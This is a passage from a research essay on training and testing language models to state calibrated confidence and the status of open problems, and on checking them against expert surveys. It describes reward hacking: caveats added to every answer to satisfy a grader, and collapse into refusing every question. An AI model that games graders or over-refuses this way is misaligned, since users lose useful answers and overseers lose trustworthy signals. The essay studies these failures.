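Accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary rewards: 62.1% against 63.0% on HotpotQA, and 72.7% against 72.9% on mathematics. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the HotpotQA gap only from 37 to 34 points, so most of the improvement came from changing the reward.

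Knowing whether an answer is right is partly a separate skill from getting it right. Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a reward of the same kind and tested it on very hard mathematics problems. It solved 40% of them, while GPT-5 solved 68%. But given a right answer and a wrong one, the small model was more confident in the right one 90% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.

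Three papers from 2026 extend the method. *RL-ARC* also uses the confidence a model expresses while still reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* trains models to consider several possible answers instead of one, which would suit a model that is unsure whether a problem is open or proved. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* trains abstention directly and compares it with RLCR plus a cut-off.

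### Training the words

Assistants mostly express confidence in words, and a model that gives well-calibrated percentages may still hedge poorly. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Band and colleagues trained a model to write long answers that help readers make well-calibrated forecasts about related questions. Asking people for forecasts throughout training would have been expensive, so they used substitutes, then confirmed that human readers' forecasts had improved. The improvement carried over to science questions, and the model also made calibrated claims in biographies, a task it hadn't trained on.

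This approach could work well for epistemic status because it scores answers by what the reader comes to believe. After each answer, a trainer could ask a simulated reader "has anyone proved this?" Answering only "yes" when asked whether Goldbach's conjecture is true would score badly, because the reader would expect a proof to exist. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

A long answer may contain one doubtful claim among many sound ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their model to attach a confidence to each step of a solution, although the training data gave only the final answer. Multiplying these confidences to get the overall confidence worked poorly for individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% overall, which may be about right for a bad solution, but giving every step the same confidence doesn't show where the mistake is. Using the lowest step confidence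 as the overall confidence encouraged the model to single out the weakest step, and separated right steps from wrong ones better.

Other researchers want a model's words to match its own confidence, whether or not that confidence is justified. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that training them to reason did not by itself improve this match. Prompts that had helped other models did not reliably help these. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead adjusts the hedges after the model has written its answer. This method works better than prompting, but it needs a good estimate of the model's confidence, and the best estimate tested requires asking the model the same question many times.

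A model can also make a weaker claim instead of hedging a strong one. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) give the example of a model that is unsure of the largest US city, which could say "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles". Their method samples many answers, groups similar ones, and writes a statement broad enough to cover several groups. It uses questions with known answers to decide how broad the statements must be to reach a chosen level of accuracy. They also trained a model to rewrite claims this way directly.

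In mathematics, a weaker claim can also stay true when newer results appear. A model trained before September 2026 can say that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246, which is still true, although "the best known bound is 246" is now wrong. But Jiang and colleagues choose the weaker claim based on the spread of the model's own answers. A method for reporting status would have to choose it based on what people have proved.

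### Training from written rules

The methods so far turn a goal into a formula, but a developer can also train a model on a written description of the behaviour it wants. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns the relevant rules and how to reason about them before answering. A grader that can see the rules then scores its answers. In Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and later judges which of two answers follows the principles better. The original experiments with both methods mainly concerned harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about honesty.

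OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its newer models follow its Model Spec better than older ones. Part of the difference comes from judging the older models by more recent rules, though OpenAI considers this effect small. The result covers the whole Spec, so it does not show how well models report epistemic status. OpenAI also says that deliberative alignment is "not a complete solution", and that expressing calibrated uncertainty may need a different technique from following instructions or respecting safety limits.

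A model can behave correctly in training for the wrong reason. A model that had learned to call every famous conjecture "open" would have been right about the Riemann hypothesis until November 2026. To catch this, a grader needs a reliable record of which claims people have settled and when, as well as its grading rule.

### Open claims have no answer to reward

All the rewards above depend on knowing whether an answer is right. Nobody knows whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so a trainer would normally leave that question out, and the model would practise only on questions with known answers. Including the question and rewarding "I don't know" isn't much better, because the model would learn to say that it doesn't know the answer rather than that nobody does.

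Independent statements create a different problem. If a trainer labels the continuum hypothesis "true" in half the examples and "false" in the other half, the squared-error penalty makes 50% the best report. That report would misrepresent what mathematicians have proved, which is that ZFC, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute the hypothesis. A model should learn this result and be nearly certain of it.

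Asking about status instead of truth avoids both problems. "What was the status of Goldbach's conjecture on 19 September 2026?" has a right answer, "open", and "Can ZFC prove the continuum hypothesis?" has the right answer "no, if ZFC is consistent". Calibration rewards and abstention thresholds then work as before, because the model's confidence is about the status. In the experiment by Khaitan and colleagues, about 5% of the "open" labels were wrong. With a penalty of 3 points for a wrong label, a label that is 95% likely to be right earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average, so the model should give it. If the user wants 99% reliability, the penalty is 99 points and the same label loses 4 points on average, so the model should search for a recent solution first.

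The difficulty is getting the right answers. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on labels such as "open" and "independent", though some of the options have partial precedents.

| Option | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|
| Labels from curated problem lists | Nothing found; a proposal |
| Labels with dates | Nothing found; a proposal |
| Contrast sets, which change one condition of a theorem | Mathematics problems altered so that they have no answer |
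| Rewards for looking the status up | Rewards that teach search agents when to abstain |

Curated lists are the easiest source of training labels, but training would also copy their mistakes. If a problem solved in 1977 is still listed as open, a model is penalized for correctly calling it solved, so it learns to predict the list rather than the problem's actual status. A list of open problems also gives every entry the same label, so a trainer would have to mix in theorems and refuted conjectures.

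Labels can also become outdated quickly. In the OEIS Open test described earlier, AI settled 30% of a list of open conjectures. On a random sample of 100 of them, Adamczewski found that a larger budget per conjecture raised the proportion settled by the best model to 44%. A model trained on undated labels from that list would have learned many false statements.

Dated labels would deal with this by including the date in the question. For the Riemann hypothesis, the right answer would be "open" for 19 November 2026 and "proved" for 22 November. With enough such pairs, a model might learn that status changes and that it should say how recent its information is. It can't learn from these labels about changes that happen after its training ends.

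A contrast set puts a claim beside a nearly identical one with a different status:

| Statement | Status | Changed statement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes | Proved | Every odd number above 3 is a sum of three primes | False, because 5 is not |
| Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186 | Proved | Infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 2 | Open in early September 2026 |
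| ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem | True | Peano arithmetic proves Goodstein's theorem | False, if Peano arithmetic is consistent |
| The Riemann hypothesis holds for all Dirichlet L-functions | Proved | It holds for all Dedekind zeta functions | Open on 1 December 2026 |

A model that recognises only the topic will get one of each pair wrong. The closest existing data come from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which alters mathematics problems so that they look reasonable but have no answer, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. It uses them to test models and to train them to recognise such problems. This teaches a model to read conditions carefully, but a problem with missing information is not an open problem. Contrast sets for status would also take more work to make, since changing a condition can produce a statement that nobody has studied, and an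 expert would have to check each one.

Rewards for searching would suit claims whose status changes after training. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for abstaining that depends on how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. *CalibraRL* (2026) does something similar for answers based on retrieved documents. Neither rewards a model for finding out whether a problem is open. To do that, a trainer could use problems settled after the model's knowledge cutoff, whose status the model would usually get wrong without a search. Rewarding a correct answer with its date would be safer than rewarding the search itself, because a model rewarded for searching could run pointless searches. Abstaining must also remain worthwhile because, as Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing.

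### Hedging everything, stock caveats and poor transfer

Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to abstain on every question. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), Jha and colleagues varied this reward for two small models, Granite and Qwen, answering medical exam questions. Granite almost never said "I don't know" when it lost half a point for doing so, and always said it when it earned 0.3 points. With the same 0.3-point reward, Qwen abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

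*KARL* (2026) explains how a model can get stuck like this. Early in training, the model gets many questions wrong, so a typical group of sampled answers has only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns more reward within such a group, and the model may stop answering before it has found any right answers. Once every answer in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are the same and learning stops. *To Answer or to Abstain* guards against this with a penalty that depends on the overall rate of refusals.

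Models can also say "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it, as happened when Jha and colleagues used questions without multiple-choice options. A trainer may therefore need to show a model some examples of "this is an open problem" before rewarding the phrase.

Stock caveats are a likely problem for status statements. If a grader checks only that an answer contains a date and a warning, the model can earn full marks by adding "as of my last update, this may be unproved" to every answer. He and colleagues found that a model trained with RLCR similarly stated confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, although its instructions allowed finer ones. Contrast sets partly address this problem, because a model rewarded only for getting both members of a pair right gains nothing by adding the same caveat to both.

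Calibration learned in one subject may not carry over to others. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, models trained with calibration rewards still had a gap of more than 20 points between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar questions. Showing the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before mathematics training reduced the gap to 18 points, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics, then tested it on SimpleQA. The gap fell from 82 points to 46, but the model was right only 6% of the time and was still far too confident.

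All these training experiments used models much smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, and the larger models may transfer the skill better. Status statements are also difficult because different fields have different standards for calling something established, and a larger model wouldn't remove that difficulty. A model trained only on mathematical examples might learn that any claim without a proof needs a caveat, and then tell a smoker that the link with lung cancer is "widely believed but unproved". Its training would also need examples from medicine and other sciences in which the right answer is a plain "yes".

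## How can a model's statements be checked against expert opinion?

A survey of experts can confirm or refute an assistant's statement that "most experts believe this". Even a unanimous survey wouldn't prove the statement "this is almost certainly true", because that is a claim about the world, not about what people believe. The two statements need different tests, and a model can pass either test and fail the other. A *reporting test* checks whether a model correctly describes what experts think, while a *confidence test* checks whether its own confidence matches how often it is right.

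### Three answers about one poll

In Gasarch's 2018 poll, 88% of respondents thought that P does not equal NP. Suppose three models that know about the poll describe the claim "P does not equal NP" in different ways:

| Answer | Reporting test | Confidence test |
|---|---|---|
| "Most experts believe it" | Correct | No score, because the model gives no confidence of its own |
| "It is certain" | Fails, because a reader would assume that all experts agree and that a proof exists | Counts as 100% confidence, with no penalty if the claim is true and the largest possible penalty if it is false |
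| "Experts are divided" | Misleading, because a reader would imagine something close to an even split | No score, for the same reason as the first answer |

Quoting the poll is better than saying "most experts", which would be true even if only 51% agreed. A grader could compare wordings by asking readers what share of experts they think agree, then checking their guesses against the poll. If the poll found 88% agreement, and readers guessed 80% after reading "most experts" and 50% after reading "experts are divided", the errors would be 8 and 38 percentage points.

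Nobody can yet score a model's claim that P certainly does not equal NP, because the problem is still open. Even a proof wouldn't show that 100% confidence had been reasonable, so a confidence test needs many claims. Suppose a model calls 100 conjectures certain and 90 turn out to be true. Its average squared error is 0.10, compared with 0.09 if it had given each conjecture a 90% probability. That difference is small, so the grader should also report the 10-point gap between the model's confidence and its success rate.

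### ClimateX: recovering the IPCC's ratings

*ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tests models against the IPCC's climate reports, whose authors rate their confidence in many of their findings. The researchers collected 8,094 sentences that ended with a rating, such as "(medium confidence)". For 300 of these sentences, they hid the rating and asked three models whether it was "low", "medium", "high" or "very high".

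GPT-4 got 44.3% right, or 47.0% after seeing four examples. Random guessing would give 25%, and three people without expertise in climate science scored about 36%. On average, all three models overstated the certainty of the "low" and "medium" findings.

Some of the right answers may have come from memory. GPT-3.5 was about twice as good at telling the ratings apart in the report published before its knowledge cutoff as in the two published later, though the reports also covered different subjects, which could explain the difference.

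*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.7% without web search and 89.3% with it. The researchers concluded that access to evidence mattered more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online, with the ratings printed beside the sentences, so a search could have found the answers. Looking up the rating is a good way to report the IPCC's view, but it doesn't show that a model can judge the evidence itself.

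Longer reasoning mostly didn't help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a little, 35.7% with somewhat more, and 41.7% again with the most. Reasoning also made its ratings more overconfident.

The wording of the sentences revealed some of the answers. A much smaller model, trained on the other 7,794 sentences, scored 53.7%. Instead of rating all 300 sentences directly, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for certain words. It rated a sentence "high" if it contained "very likely", for example. The program scored 40.7%, better than the three people, even though it mixed up the IPCC's separate scales for probability and confidence.

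These models are all old now, so their scores are weak evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026. Models also answer the test with a label, whereas users read sentences, and a grader has to judge how confident a sentence sounds. GPT-4o made that judgement in *ScienceMeter* (2025) and agreed with human evaluators only 75.9% of the time. Errors that frequent could hide small differences between models.

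### How researchers measure expert opinion

Checking whether a model reports expert opinion accurately requires knowing what experts think, and often nobody has asked them. Vickers (2026) notes in *Could it be aliens?* that news reports about a scientific controversy usually quote a few experts, whose views may not be typical.

*Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a quick way to survey many scientists. Each scientist receives a short email, usually from someone at their institution, with a link to one statement and five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first statement was that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life* (Vickers, Cowie and colleagues)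 reports using the same method with astrobiologists, days after two announcements of possible alien life in 2025.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey was much longer. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that each participant had to respond to at least 50 questions.

Physicists have answered several recent surveys. For Gibney's *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (2025), the journal Nature emailed 15,582 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, according to Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can't Agree on Anything*. Chen, Halper and Afshordi polled people at a conference for *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025). For *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), Afshordi, Halper and colleagues put a questionnaire on the website of Physics Magazine, where any reader could answer it.

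| Who answered | Invited | Replies | Response rate | One result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in 12 countries, 2023 | 20,085 | 6,807 | 33.9% | 93.2% agreed with the statement about COVID-19 |
| Astrobiologists, spring 2025 | 1,270 | 496 | 39.1% | 6.6% agreed that scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b |
| Astrobiologists, autumn 2025 | 1,270 | 424 | 33.4% | 15.1% agreed that scientists had probably found ancient life in a rock on Mars |
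| Philosophers, 2020 | 7,685 | 1,785 | 23% | 66.9% accepted or leaned towards atheism |
| Quantum researchers, 2025 | 15,582 | 1,101 | 7% | 36% preferred the Copenhagen interpretation |
| Physicists at a conference, 2024 | 151 | 85 | 56% | 38% thought dark energy was constant |
| Readers of Physics Magazine, 2025 | Open to all | 1,675 | Unknown | 24% thought dark energy was constant |

A low response rate matters if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Halfway through the COVID-19 survey, 95.2% of respondents had agreed, but the final figure was 93.2%, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. People who never replied may differ even more.

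Surveys can also test how well someone knows what experts in a field think. In 2009 PhilPapers asked 727 people to predict the results of its first survey. A model could do the same for a survey that came out after its knowledge cutoff, and a grader could average the gaps between the predicted and actual percentages.

### How wording and counting change the result

At CONICET, Argentina's main public research institution, only 78% of respondents agreed with the statement about COVID-19. Six months later, Vickers and colleagues replaced "beyond reasonable doubt" with a Spanish phrase meaning "scientific evidence shows us", and 142 of 143 respondents agreed. The surveys took place at different times and not all the same people replied, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. But scientists at CONICET probably hadn't doubted the virus in the first survey. Some may have objected to the original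 wording, or expected a philosophical question because a philosopher had sent the email.

The answer options in a survey also affect its results. The Nature survey combined the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics with a different view, consistent histories, in a single option, which 15% chose. Nature later said in a correction that the two don't belong together. In the Big Mysteries Survey, which listed them separately, many worlds got 11.0% and consistent histories 5.2%. An assistant that cites the Nature survey for "15% of physicists favour many worlds" may therefore overstate support for that interpretation.

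Researchers must also decide how to count the answers. The PhilPapers Survey let philosophers choose more than one theory of ethics. When every choice is counted, 32.1% favoured deontology, which emphasises duties, and 30.6% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. When only the answers of those who chose a single theory are counted, consequentialism was ahead of deontology, by 21.4% to 19.7%.

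Neutral answers cause a similar problem. Vickers, Taylor and McMahon report in *Do aliens exist?* that 86.6% of 521 astrobiologists thought basic extraterrestrial life likely. According to Bizz Buzz's *Extra-terrestrial life experts remain divided over their existence*, the figure is 97.8% if neutral answers don't count. A grader should accept either figure if the model's statement makes clear how neutral answers are treated.

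Because of such effects, Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing surveys that use the same method rather than looking for a fixed percentage that counts as consensus. If a survey finds 93% agreement on the cause of COVID-19, a similar statement about climate change shouldn't need a higher figure to count as a solid consensus. The most popular answer may also have little support. In the Big Mysteries Survey, string theory was the most popular named theory of quantum gravity, with 18.9%. An assistant could call it "the most popular proposal" but not "the consensus".

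### Checks that don't depend on opinion

For mathematical claims, a grader can often check the status directly. Every theorem in Lean's library Mathlib has a machine-checked proof, so Mathlib is a good source of claims that a model should call proved. A claim that is missing from Mathlib isn't necessarily open, because the library leaves out many theorems that mathematicians have proved. Lists such as Thomas Bloom's collection of Erdős problems can supply open claims, but a grader should search for recent solutions before each test and record the date.

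A tester can use these sources to check what a model says about a claim's status, but testing its confidence that a conjecture is true requires an answer the model couldn't have seen. Many conjectures were settled in 2026, so a tester could take a model whose training ended before the results appeared, turn off web search, ask how likely each conjecture is to be true, and score the answers by squared error.

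Suppose that, of six conjectures from earlier sections, the Riemann hypothesis, the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP turned out to be true, while the 3SUM conjecture, the APSP conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis turned out to be false. A model that had given each a 90% chance of being true would have an average squared error of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving each 50%.

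Six conjectures are far too few to judge a model, and choosing them after the results came out makes the test unfair. Conjectures that a single counterexample can disprove may also be easier to settle, which would make false conjectures too common in the test. A better test would use a long list of conjectures fixed in advance, record the model's confidence in each, and report how many remain unsettled. The OEIS Open results suggest that enough conjectures could be settled quickly, at least if they are obscure.

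Developers may continue to train a model on newer material after its stated cutoff, so a tester should first ask the model whether anyone has settled the conjecture, and leave the conjecture out of the test if the answer includes the result.

If experts gave their own probabilities for the same list, the test would also show whether the model or the experts were more accurate.

### Should an assistant defer to the experts?

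Combining many judgements can cancel out individual mistakes. If eleven experts each have a 70% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. Experts may also have done the experiments or tried to prove the conjecture, while a model may only have read about that work. A model that is wrong will also give the same bad advice to everyone who asks.

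A press release about the planet K2-18b described the "strongest hints yet" of life beyond the solar system, but only 6.6% of astrobiologists agreed that scientists had probably found life there. An assistant that gave this striking new result more weight than expert opinion could have seriously misled its users.

The main reply is that experts' mistakes are often not independent, so many of them can miss the same thing, as happened with the faster method for 3SUM. Vickers and colleagues note that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the US, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, while scientists in South Africa were more open to it. A survey in any one of these countries would partly have measured the local scientific culture.

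A model has the strongest case for departing from the consensus when it has evidence that others can check. If a model had found the faster 3SUM method before anyone else, and Lean had accepted the proof, the number of experts who believed the conjecture would no longer have been a reason to believe it.

A model may be wrong about how good its evidence is, as ChatGPT was in its conversations with Allan Brooks. It should therefore disagree with a strong expert consensus only if it has a proof or calculation that others can repeat, or if its past predictions in that field have been more accurate than the experts'. No model appears to have such a record of predictions for mathematical conjectures yet.

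A model can defer to experts without treating the percentage who agree as a probability. Vickers and colleagues convert each expert's answer into a probability, from 5% for "strongly disagree" to 95% for "strongly agree", with 50% for "neutral". The average is 28.4% for life on K2-18b and 40.8% for ancient life in the Martian rock. But a neutral answer may mean only that the expert prefers not to speculate. Without the neutral answers, the averages fall to about 20% and 35%.

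### Which experts, and how recently?

A smaller group of specialists may know more about a question but have a narrower range of views. In the Nature survey, 36% of all respondents preferred the Copenhagen interpretation, in which measuring an object makes it take on a definite state, compared with 20% of those who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum mechanics. These researchers have probably thought harder about the question, but people who find the Copenhagen interpretation unsatisfying may also be more likely to enter their field.

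In the PhilPapers Survey, philosophers of religion were much more likely than other philosophers to say that a designer explains why the laws of nature allow life. Their training may have persuaded them, or people who already believed in a designer may have chosen the subject. An assistant can give both the specialists' figure and the figure for all respondents.

For some questions, the choice of experts makes little difference: 93.5% of physicists agreed with the statement about COVID-19, almost the same as the overall figure. But a loose definition of "expert" can make a small minority look important. Vickers and colleagues discuss a list of more than 1,000 people who reject the theory of evolution, which includes civil engineers and computer scientists. A definition that broad covers at least 10 million scientists, so 1,000 dissenters would be at most 0.01% of them. An assistant that used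 the list to say "scientists are divided" would fail a test of whether it reports expert opinion accurately.

Surveys also go out of date. At the 2024 conference, 38% of respondents thought that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, was constant, and 16% thought it changed over time. In the Big Mysteries Survey a year later, the figures were 24.0% and 25.9%. Between the two surveys, new observations had suggested that dark energy might be changing. But the second survey reached a much broader group, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from people changing their minds.

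An assistant should give a survey's date and mention any major result since then. Gasarch's 2018 poll came before OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Vickers and colleagues plan to repeat both of their 2025 surveys in 2028, which will give better evidence about how opinion changes.

Where no survey exists, an assistant can cite a recent review or an official assessment and say whose view that source gives. It can also say "I haven't found a survey on this". A reporting test should include questions that no survey covers and mark down any model that makes up a percentage.

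### What if the experts have asked a model?

Surveys will become less useful as a check on models if experts get their opinions from those models. Suppose 60 out of 100 experts study a question for themselves, and 36 of them answer "yes". The other 40 ask the same assistant and all adopt its answer, which is also "yes". A survey would find 76% support, although only 60% of those who studied the question themselves answered "yes". If developers train the next model on that result, it may become more confident without any new evidence.

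"Most experts believe it" would still be accurate, because 76 of the 100 experts do, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the claim is true. Survey organisers could ask respondents whether they had consulted an assistant and publish each group's results separately. Machine-checked proofs and new experiments would also avoid the problem, because their results don't depend on what anyone believes.

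### Reporting a consensus and disagreeing with it

An assistant can disagree with experts and still report their views accurately, as long as it keeps the two apart. If a model had discovered the faster 3SUM method, it could have said:

"Researchers widely believe the 3SUM conjecture, but I think it is false. I have found an algorithm that breaks the proposed limit. Lean accepts the proof, but nobody else has checked it yet."

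When an assistant has only an opinion to offer, it should make that clear. About the Martian rock, it could say:

"In a survey of 424 astrobiologists in autumn 2025, 15% agreed that scientists had probably found ancient life in this rock, 45% disagreed and 40% were neutral. My guess is a chance of about 10%, because similar features can form without life. The astrobiologists know this too, so I would give their view more weight than mine."

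A grader can check the model's description of expert opinion immediately, and can score the model's own confidence later if someone settles the question. The two scores should stay separate, because a model that turns out to be right about the rock could still have misreported what astrobiologists thought.
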